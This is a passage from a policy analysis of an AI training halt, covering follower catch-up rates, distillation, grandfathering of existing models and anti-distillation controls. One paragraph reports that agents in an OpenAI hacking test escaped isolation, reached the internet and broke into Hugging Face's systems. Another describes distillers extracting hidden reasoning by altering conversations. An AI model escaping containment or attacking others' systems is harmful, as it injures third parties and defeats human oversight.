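Finally, Shah thought the method overstates catch-up because later models are more closely tuned to benchmarks and have seen more of the test questions. Later models are also more likely to reason at length, which moves some of the cost from training to use. The newer of the two Qwen models wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, while the older one wrote 8.5 million. Scher thinks this shift matters little for catastrophic risk, because running a model is cheap compared with what an attacker could spend.

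The two forecasts ended up close. Shah forecast 3×10^23 FLOP for the same test, about a 13-fold fall in a year, and agreed that 3× was too low.

### How far behind followers are now

A lag measured in months does not depend on compute estimates. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier measured a gap of three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since October 2025 as a slight widening.

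More recent estimates of the gap are a little longer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026, scores 162 on Epoch AI's index. StanislavKrym pointed out in a reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that GPT-5.5 Pro had passed that level exactly six months earlier. The British government's AI safety institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

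The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some of the apparent closeness on public benchmarks therefore probably comes from tuning models to those tests.

Most of these lags measure the time since a closed model first reached the follower's present level. During a halt, the relevant figure is how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. If frontier training had stopped then, GLM's developers would have had nine points to make up, and we could not have inferred from the 3.4-month lag how long that would take.

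Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Are Open Models Catching Up?* for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. They divided the history of language models into three eras, ran a different set of benchmarks for each, and counted the months until an open model matched the era's first closed model.

In the reasoning era, a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 after 8.5 months. In the current agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that each generation of open models takes half as long to catch up as the last. Their trend covers just three eras, and the latest comparison only partly supports it, because six months is 71 percent of 8.5, not half. The researchers still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on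 their benchmarks.

Release dates also understate the leaders' advantage. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues allow for a delay of about 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5. In a halt, the leaders would keep every model they had finished, released or not. A follower five months behind the best released model could be eight or nine months behind the best finished one.

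### Chasing a fixed target

A simple model turns catch-up rates into months. Suppose the leaders stop, and a follower has less compute than went into their best model. It matches them once the compute needed for that level has fallen to what it has. If G is the shortfall and r is the yearly catch-up rate, this takes

months = 12 × log G / log r

| Catch-up rate | Tenfold shortfall | 66-fold shortfall |
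|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 25 months | 46 months |
| 10× | 12 | 22 |
| 20× | 9 | 17 |
| 60× | 7 | 12 |

A developer trying to match GPT-5 with the compute used for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, faces roughly a tenfold shortfall. Epoch AI estimates 5.8×10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and, much more speculatively, 6.6×10^25 for GPT-5. A developer trying to match GPT-5 with a new model under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP faces the 66-fold shortfall. At the ends of Scher's interval, closing a tenfold shortfall takes 40 months at 2× a year and five months at 200×.

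The model assumes that the capability level the follower is trying to reach stays fixed, that the follower's compute stays constant, and that its methods are as good as the leaders' on the first day. It also assumes that past catch-up rates continue during the halt. Training takes no time in the model, but Epoch AI suggests that a new run takes about three months even when a developer knows exactly how to do it. Adding that time lengthens the model's estimate from nine months to about a year.

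DeepSeek's pursuit of o1 offers a rough test. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1. Closing a tenfold shortfall in 8.5 months corresponds to 26× a year, not far from Scher's forecast. But the same update of R1 scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's index, against 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out only three months earlier and took about eight times as much compute. That corresponds to roughly 4,000× a year. DeepSeek already had efficient methods when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and did not improve them eightfold in three months, so the third assumption was wrong in a way that helped DeepSeek.

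The model also combines gains from distillation with other gains, though a halt would affect the two differently. Scher's rate includes distillation, because Scher saw no reason to exclude models that had learned from other models. The older 3× rate mostly reflects a period before developers could train on text from strong chatbots. A different version of the model therefore treats distillation as a one-time saving and applies the 3× rate to the remaining shortfall.

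Suppose the saving is fivefold, which fits Epoch AI's estimate. A tenfold shortfall then shrinks to twofold, which takes 7.6 months to close at 3× a year. Without a teacher the follower would need 25 months, so access to one saves about a year and a half. If the halt also stopped all improvement in methods, the remaining twofold shortfall would never close.

This version gives almost the same answer as the 20× rate, but its policy implications differ. Cutting off the teacher might make little difference if catch-up is a steady 20× a year from many sources, but cutting it off early would make a large difference if the teacher provides most of the saving at once. The measured rates cannot show which is right, because nobody knows which models in the data learned from others.

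### What a halt would change

Past catch-up rates come from years when the frontier kept advancing, which helped followers even when they were trying to match an older model. A developer trying to match GPT-4 in 2025 could learn from much stronger models. During a halt, a follower trying to match the best model would have no stronger one to learn from, so its progress would probably slow as it approached that model's level.

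Growing compute helped too. According to Epoch AI's essay, some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, replacing an older design called the LSTM with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3×10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from two changes in how developers build and train models. If much of the measured progress came from applying a few such ideas at larger scale, that progress would slow under a compute cap.

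The extrapolation is long, since none of the experiments went beyond 10^18 FLOP. Models have also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. The essay attributes this improvement mostly to better data, which followers could keep working on during a halt.

Some past gains were also unusually large. A table in the same essay includes an estimated gain of roughly tenfold for early reasoning models on tests such as GPQA and MATH. Scher's data, which run from 2023 to 2025, include the switch to reasoning models. A halt might begin just before another such change, or followers might go years without one.

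The rules of the halt would also affect how fast the gap closes. Under the MIRI draft, an old base model could improve only through better post-training. Better pre-training methods would help only new models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, which start further behind. The catch-up rates combine gains from both stages, so neither route would close the gap at the full rate.

A halt would also remove some obstacles. At present, a developer that copies a leader's new method needs months to train with it, and the leaders move on in the meantime. Epoch AI gives the example of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. During a halt, a follower could spend seven months copying a method without the leaders pulling further ahead. Methods the leaders had kept secret could also continue to leak,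 for instance through researchers who change jobs.

### Research under a compute cap

Whether methods keep improving under a compute cap depends on how much compute it takes to discover them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original papers to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was, then counted how many of the improvements could have been discovered under various caps.

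About half of the improvements would have been possible with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer took 4×10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under an hour at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, but some of these needed a lot of hardware. Researchers tested ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many chips, on the equivalent of about 50 H100s, which under the MIRI draft would have to be in a monitored facility.

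Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. In the simple model, if each improvement contributed equally and half of them disappeared, the time to catch up would double, from nine months to 18 at the 20× rate. But their contributions are far from equal. The transformer was one of the most valuable improvements and one of the least compute-intensive to develop, so a cap could have blocked half the improvements and still allowed much of the progress.

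The study could understate or overstate how much compute research needs. It counts only the experiments in the published papers and leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy much of what the leaders do. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would probably run smaller experiments and look for ideas that need less. Barnett did not cover post-training, where an old base model has the most room to improve during a halt.

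Caps might become more restrictive as research requires more compute. Among improvements that needed substantial compute, the amount required grew about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the median would reach about 10^24 FLOP in 2028. To stop discoveries that need little compute, a halt would have to restrict research itself, as the MIRI draft does. Barnett also thinks caps need legal measures alongside them. A ban on research would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than an hour-long experiment on 16 chips.

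### If only the United States slows

A halt that covers only American companies needs its own estimate, because Chinese developers could continue to increase their compute. In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer considered this case, assuming that no deal with China is possible and that American companies pace themselves anyway. Their division of Chinese ability into homegrown and US-derived parts offers a way to estimate how much progress would continue. Besides distillation and the other sources mentioned earlier, they count as US-derived the training environments bought from American suppliers, in which models practise tasks, and the researchers who return to China from American companies.

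The time needed to catch up depends heavily on how much of the follower's progress is US-derived. In the earlier example, a follower seven points behind that gained 12 points a year caught up seven months after the leaders stopped. If four of those 12 points were US-derived and that part ended immediately, the follower would need 10.5 months, and if eight were, it would need 21. In practice the US-derived part would fade gradually, since the follower could still learn from existing models and stolen methods would remain useful.

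Nobody has a good measurement of how much of the catching up comes from distillation and how much from Chinese labs' own work. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who said this was not the only explanation for the narrowing gap. The two also depend on each other, because homegrown reinforcement learning may achieve little without American models' outputs to start from. Removing one could therefore slow progress by more than its share.

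*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible for the part of China's progress that derives from US work, compared with a world in which the American frontier keeps advancing. But the gap could still narrow, because China's homegrown progress would continue.

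Abu Baker argues that the present gap is wide enough for American companies to slow down for a month or so without losing the lead to China. That seems right for a month. But the gap is little help in predicting the outcome of a halt of several years, which would depend largely on how fast China progresses on its own.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that a lead of a few months is illusory if China can close most of it by distilling American models, stealing their weights or copying secret methods. In his view, the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. He estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart can do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American company could therefore give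 up some of its lead and still keep pace with China using only part of its compute.

A full halt would remove that advantage in research but not the one in running models. If Chinese developers matched the best American model after a year, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies as China, as long as its lead in compute lasted.

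## What a halt does with models that already exist

A compute cap limits training but doesn't affect models that have already been trained. Most proposals for a halt would let people keep using those models but make it illegal to train them again. This arrangement, known as grandfathering, largely determines how good a teacher model followers will have. A coalition could decide what happens to some of these models but would have almost no say over others.

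### Who can learn from them, and who can withdraw them

Anyone with enough chips can use an open-weight model as a teacher, with any distillation technique. Barnett considers the release of a model's weights almost impossible to reverse. Even if a developer shared the weights with only a few partners, the authorities could not be sure that no other copies existed. A model's size is a partial obstacle to running it unmonitored. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, these take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 H100s, while the MIRI draft lets anyone keep at most 16 unmonitored. Compressed to three bits each, with some loss of quality, they would fit on 14.

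Any customer can train another model on the output of a closed model offered as a service, but only on the text it returns. The company can switch the service off within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), Anthropic restored access in stages by July 1, after training a filter against the bypass that had prompted the order.

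Switching a model off does not delete it. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Customers also keep the answers they have already saved. If MiniMax did collect 100 billion tokens from Claude, it could keep training student models on them after Claude was switched off.

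Companies also routinely retire old models, because each one they keep in service adds to their costs. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. During a halt, no better models would arrive to replace the strongest teachers, so they would probably stay in service much longer than they do now.

An unreleased model can teach only its developer's own models, unless someone steals it. It is the easiest kind to keep out of use, since no customer depends on it, but the hardest to check, since outsiders may not know it exists. Its abilities could still spread if the developer trained a smaller model on its outputs, within the cap, and sold access to that model. Followers could then distill the smaller model without access to the original.

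### Why the MIRI draft leaves old models in use

Scher and colleagues grandfather the 50 to 100 models already above the cap because many had public weights, and a ban on using those would be unenforceable. Their draft limits post-training instead of use. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, set the same limit.

The 1963 test ban treaty is a precedent for an agreement that exempts activities inspectors cannot check. It prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect.

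The other reason is safety. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that using existing models would speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Inspection is then far simpler, because inspectors only need to check whether chips are training a new model, which is easier than finding out what an old model is working on. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could require slow cables instead of reading anyone's conversations.

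Grandfathering also makes the agreement easier to accept. Countries that joined could keep using their AI chips under supervision, while those that stayed out could not buy new ones from members. Barnett adds that restraint becomes politically harder as people come to depend on AI, and that letting them keep existing models makes it easier.

The draft lets its technical body test models trained under the agreement to see whether the limits need to change. But the article on these tests does not cover older models that nobody trains further, even though they would be the strongest in existence.

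### Whether 2026 models are still safe to run

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) makes the safety assumption an explicit condition, under which a halt can leave existing models in use only as long as none of them is "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett applies this term to any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

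Once such a model exists, the halt has to cover using models as well as training them. Inspectors would need to pick out forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, from everything else the chips are doing, or confirm that the chips run only approved models. They would also have to monitor very small clusters, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult and that never training such a model would be far easier.

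Some of the best public evidence on direct harm comes from hacking tests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reviews a test of Kimi K3 alongside closed models by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. One part was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In another, the models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to find out the most those models could do.

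| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| V8 flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. As recently as March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could finish a comparable simulation. Still, the simulated company was weakly defended, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that real AI-run attacks have so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An open model that breaks into a poorly protected network one time in ten is a serious nuisance but well short of a catastrophe.

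The closed models are harder to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Perez writes that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Seven hundred of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for failing to contain the models and reject the claim that the models went rogue. Whatever the cause, a compute cap would not have applied, because nobody was training anything at the time.

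The assumption looks weakest for research. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted a way to slow automated AI research, which suggests they thought their companies' models could soon do much of it, if they weren't already. The MIRI draft would enforce its research ban by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett warns that such restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

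So the assumption of August 2025 probably still holds for open-weight models, but it is doubtful for the strongest closed ones. Barnett's definition complicates even the open-weight case, because it includes anything a person could modify to become dangerous. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero took about an eighth of the draft's post-training limit, so a developer could legally make an old model much more skilled, at least if inspectors approved the run. Testers would therefore have to train each model for harmful tasks, up to that limit, before calling it safe to leave in use.

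### Five ways to treat old models

A coalition could let everyone use old models or restrict them in one of four ways. The table compares these options by how much of the models' benefit people would keep, how well each would prevent catching up, and whether inspectors could enforce it.

| Option | Benefit kept | Catching up prevented | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grandfathering | all | none | none needed |
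| Use allowed, training on outputs banned | nearly all | most, if developers obey | feasible for large runs only |
| Limits on modification | nearly all | large student runs | feasible for large runs only |
| Withdrawal of the strongest closed models | older and open models only | further teaching by the best models | quick for public services, hard for private use |
| Custody of the weights | depends on whether the custodian runs the model | further teaching, including by the developer | needs new hardware and proof that no copies remain |

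**Banning training on outputs** would be the most direct response to catching up by distillation. Users could still ask a model to repair a program, but no developer could train on the repaired program. The ban would also end a lot of ordinary work, including that of the small company that taught its model to find errors. For runs above the reporting threshold, inspectors could confirm which data a developer used by repeating parts of the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out who or what wrote the data, and smaller runs would not be inspected at all.

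A limit on modification applies only to the student model, not the teacher. It would stop a follower from giving an old base model a very large amount of further training, but it would allow the 13-hour distillation run described earlier. Its advantage is that inspectors only have to measure compute, not trace where a text came from.

**Withdrawing the strongest models** would hurt users the most. Anthropic says Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost it without warning or any contractual remedy, and they advise such countries to protect themselves partly by using open-weight models. If many did so, the threat of withdrawal would increase demand for open-weight models, the only teacher models that nobody can withdraw.

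The June order shows that a government can remove a closed model from the market in an evening, but the legal basis was improvised. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could resume. In a halt, a rival government would also need proof that the company was not still using the model privately, which nobody had to provide in June.

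**Custody** is meant to solve this problem by taking the weights out of the developer's sole control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that the model runs elsewhere only with a key from an oversight body. Several parties could each hold part of the key, so that the United States and China would both have to agree before anyone used the model. The hardware needs another one to five years of research. Even then, the developer could misuse the model inside its own secured facility.

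Such locks come too late for models that already exist. Barnett points out that ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves many checkpoints, and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. A custodian could hold an official copy, but the coalition would still have to watch the chips that could run an unofficial one.

A model held in custody can stay in use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a joint project could send its weights to a licensed company or agency in each member country, which would then sell access to the model. It compares the project to President Eisenhower's proposal for an international bank to hold the world's fissile material. People would keep most of the model's benefit, but anyone who could buy enough of its answers could still use them to train another model.

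If a model is too dangerous to use, there is a case for destroying every copy the authorities can find. *On model weight preservation*, a post about Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights, argues that keeping the weights of such a model could be reckless, because someone might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. A reply compares offline storage to the sealed vials in which laboratories still keep smallpox, but the comparison works only if no other copies of the model exist.

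The options can be combined, and the sensible choice depends on the type of model. Only the rules on modification and training data can apply to models with public weights. Unreleased models are the best candidates for custody, since no customers would lose access and these models may be the most dangerous. Closed models in public use pose the hardest choice, because the access that makes them useful also allows others to distill them.

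### The rush before a start date

Delay makes all of these options worse. Suppose the frontier gains one point a month on some scale and the best open-weight model is six months behind. If a halt starts when the frontier is at 100, open models are at 94, and the coalition can still withdraw or lock up any model above that level. If the halt starts six months later, the frontier is at 106 and open models have reached 100, so the capabilities the coalition could have withheld earlier are permanently public.

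In practice this happens in jumps. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for July 27. During those 11 days, Moonshot or the Chinese government could still have kept the weights private.

Announcing the start date in advance gives developers another reason to hurry. The company that trains the best model normally stays ahead for a few months, but its lead could last for years if nobody else may train at that scale. At the speed assumed earlier for 16 H100s, 100,000 of them would perform 10^27 FLOP in four months. That is a thousand times the draft's limit for a new model and about 15 times Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5. The run would have to finish before the start date, because after that the draft would allow only 10^23 FLOP of further training, a ten-thousandth of what the run used. A developer trying to meet that deadline would be tempted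 to skip safety checks that might delay the run.

Distillation reduces the reward for a last large training run before a halt, because a lead is worth less if followers can copy most of it within a year or so. Strictly protecting the leaders' models would therefore make such a run more attractive. A coalition that planned to restrict access would have to be especially careful about how it announced the halt.

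A company that expects a halt to cut off its income from a closed model has less to lose by publishing the weights early, and once it has done so, no government can take the model away from its users. Followers could buy as many answers as possible before the halt. At about four bytes per token, 100 billion tokens fit on a single 400-gigabyte drive. Barnett expects that states might also stockpile chips before a ban to keep some unmonitored capacity.

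A treaty can hardly take anyone by surprise, and developers might have years of warning. Scher and colleagues outline a staged path that starts with joint declarations and exchanges of information, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and only later imposes the ban. A national order can be much faster, as the one in June was, but it binds only one country's companies.

One remedy is to backdate the rule. The coalition could announce that any large model finished after negotiations open will count as new and have to be taken out of service when the halt begins. To prove which models were older, developers could register a hash of each one on the opening day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code, so nobody could register a model that did not exist yet. Backdating would make a last training run much less profitable for developers that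 keep their weights private. It would not affect weights published in the meantime, so the coalition would also need to freeze open releases of the strongest models immediately.

### Battleships and nuclear weapons

Governments have agreed before to give up powerful weapons they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and to comply, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large ships that the treaty listed by name. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties as precedents for setting a limit below what already exists. A coalition with enough political will could therefore decide against grandfathering existing models.

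The naval talks also produced a dispute over the battleship *Mutsu*, which Japan commissioned in October 1921, a few weeks before the conference opened. The Americans regarded it as unfinished and wanted it scrapped. Japan refused and kept it, and in return the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. A laboratory that finished a huge training run just before a halt could put its government in Japan's position.

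The comparison fails on verification. Inspectors can confirm that a battleship is gone by watching a shipyard cut it up, but watching a model's owner delete the weights doesn't prove the model is gone, because the owner may have kept a copy. The closest equivalent to scrapping ships would be to destroy or switch off the chips that run the models. The MIRI draft requires this only where inspectors cannot otherwise be sure what the chips are doing, because doing so would also end the permitted uses.

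The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, grandfathered existing weapons. It recognised as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a device before January 1, 1967. That date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, which gives some precedent for backdating. Five countries qualified, and every other member had to renounce nuclear weapons. The treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb.

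A halt with grandfathering would create a similar inequality. The leading companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, would keep models that nobody else could legally train from scratch. The MIRI draft would add a political inequality by giving the United States and China a veto. The earlier *Tentative Draft* spread power more widely, through a council of 15. It reserved seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

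Under the nuclear treaty, the five countries allowed to keep their weapons may not transfer them to anyone or help countries without them make their own. The MIRI draft bans sharing prohibited research but puts no comparable duty on the owners of grandfathered models, who may go on selling access to companies that are training student models. The nuclear treaty also promised its other members the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons, and inspectors can check that reactor fuel stays in reactors. For AI, the obvious benefit to offer is access to the best existing models, but the answers a country receives for peaceful purposes are also what it would need to train a student model.

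## Limiting access to the strongest models

AI companies already try to stop customers from training rival models on the answers they buy from closed models. During a halt, the controls companies use for this would be the main obstacle to distilling a closed frontier model. In 2026, American companies and agencies described how Chinese developers had been getting around such controls, and Anthropic published figures on how much its stricter controls had helped.

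### Controls and the techniques they impede

The simplest control is the contract. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit unauthorised distillation, but the company can enforce them only against customers it can identify. It can do little more than close the account of a customer using a false name in another country.

Customer checks are supposed to prevent such accounts. For national security reasons, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026, it said it had tightened verification in its programmes for schools, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers most often used those programmes to open false accounts. Every distillation technique starts with access to the model, so these checks impede them all.

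Hiding the model's reasoning blocks fine-tuning on written reasoning. Claude returns its reasoning to customers' software in encrypted form, and the software sends it back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers found that they could get Claude to reveal this reasoning by altering earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the remedy, in which Anthropic's servers now check that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are the ones that produced the reasoning, and return an error if anything has changed. The check applies to every account on the newest models, but on several slightly older ones it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026, where the company sees the most abuse.

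Withholding token probabilities prevents two other techniques, matching probabilities and on-policy distillation. Neither measure stops a follower from collecting answers, grades or new tasks.

Usage monitoring is the main defence against that kind of collection. A single request for an expert data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Monitoring therefore works best against distillers who need many similar answers. A set of 5,000 well-chosen problems, the size of some of the datasets described earlier, would be much harder to notice.

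A company can also release a model only to approved customers, which blocks every distillation technique for everyone else. Anthropic lets only approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research use Claude Mythos 5.2. But according to its November 2026 announcement, Anthropic also sells the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse. The restriction on Mythos therefore limits who can use the model for hacking but does little to prevent distillation.

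Finally, companies can share information. Anthropic passes technical signs of distillation to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, so that a distiller cannot simply move to another company.

| Control | Techniques it impedes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | all, on paper | customers with false names |
| Customer checks | all | resold access |
| Hidden reasoning | fine-tuning on written reasoning | answers, grades and tasks |
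| Withheld probabilities | matching probabilities, on-policy distillation | answers, grades and tasks |
| Usage monitoring | any that needs many similar requests | small or varied collections |
| Restricted release | all, for outsiders | approved customers |
| Information sharing | all, when distillers use several providers | providers that do not take part |

### The campaigns of 2026

In its February post, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and described what each company wanted. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, for use in reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning that might lie behind finished answers. Hiding Claude's own reasoning would not have stopped the grading. Moonshot wanted examples of tool use, programming and data analysis, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax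 concentrated on programming agents. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says the three companies got access through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place. The resellers also mixed distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

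ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, about nine times the February total for all three companies. The operation targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If these exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for the earlier ones, they came to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Under the MIRI draft's limit on post-training, a student with 32 billion parameters could train on only 520 billion tokens. So if Anthropic's count is right, Alibaba may already have more text from Claude than a model of that size could legally use during a halt.

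On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), and listed the American models each had used. They wrote, for example, that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens of text from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. They added that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

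The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The public evidence on the student models does not support a claim that strong. The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory's allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The embassy had already dismissed similar claims in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Chinese officials made a more substantial defence in talks in July, arguing that distillation is a standard technique, according to the Reuters investigation of Chinese distillation. Anthropic agrees, and wrote in its February post that distillation is widely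 used and legitimate, and that frontier developers routinely distill their own models. But this defence doesn't address the allegation of fraud. The accusers object to the false accounts and broken contracts, and nobody disputes that developers everywhere train models on other models' text.

The accusing companies also have a commercial interest. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it counted the exchanges from its own records, which outsiders cannot check. It also wants stricter limits on chip sales to China. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that the company was citing distillation as a reason for these limits. In February, Anthropic had argued that people saw Chinese progress as a sign that export controls were failing only because they did not know how much of that progress came from American models. None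 of this makes the counts false, and the agencies' advisory broadly agrees with them, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data.

### The response in Washington

The White House memorandum of April 23 led to little immediate action. It committed the government to share intelligence about foreign distillation with American AI companies and to explore ways to hold distillers accountable, according to The Next Web. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he argued the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as companies get better at detecting distillation. That is reasonable while frontier models keep improving, because a developer that can no longer distill them falls behind. It would be much less true in a halt, because a distilled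 model keeps what it has learned and there would be no new frontier models for it to fall behind.

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), goes further and covers the extraction of closed American models by foreign adversaries. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government would have to assess such campaigns and publish a list of the organisations responsible, and could impose sanctions on them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on April 22, a week after its introduction. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that it would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

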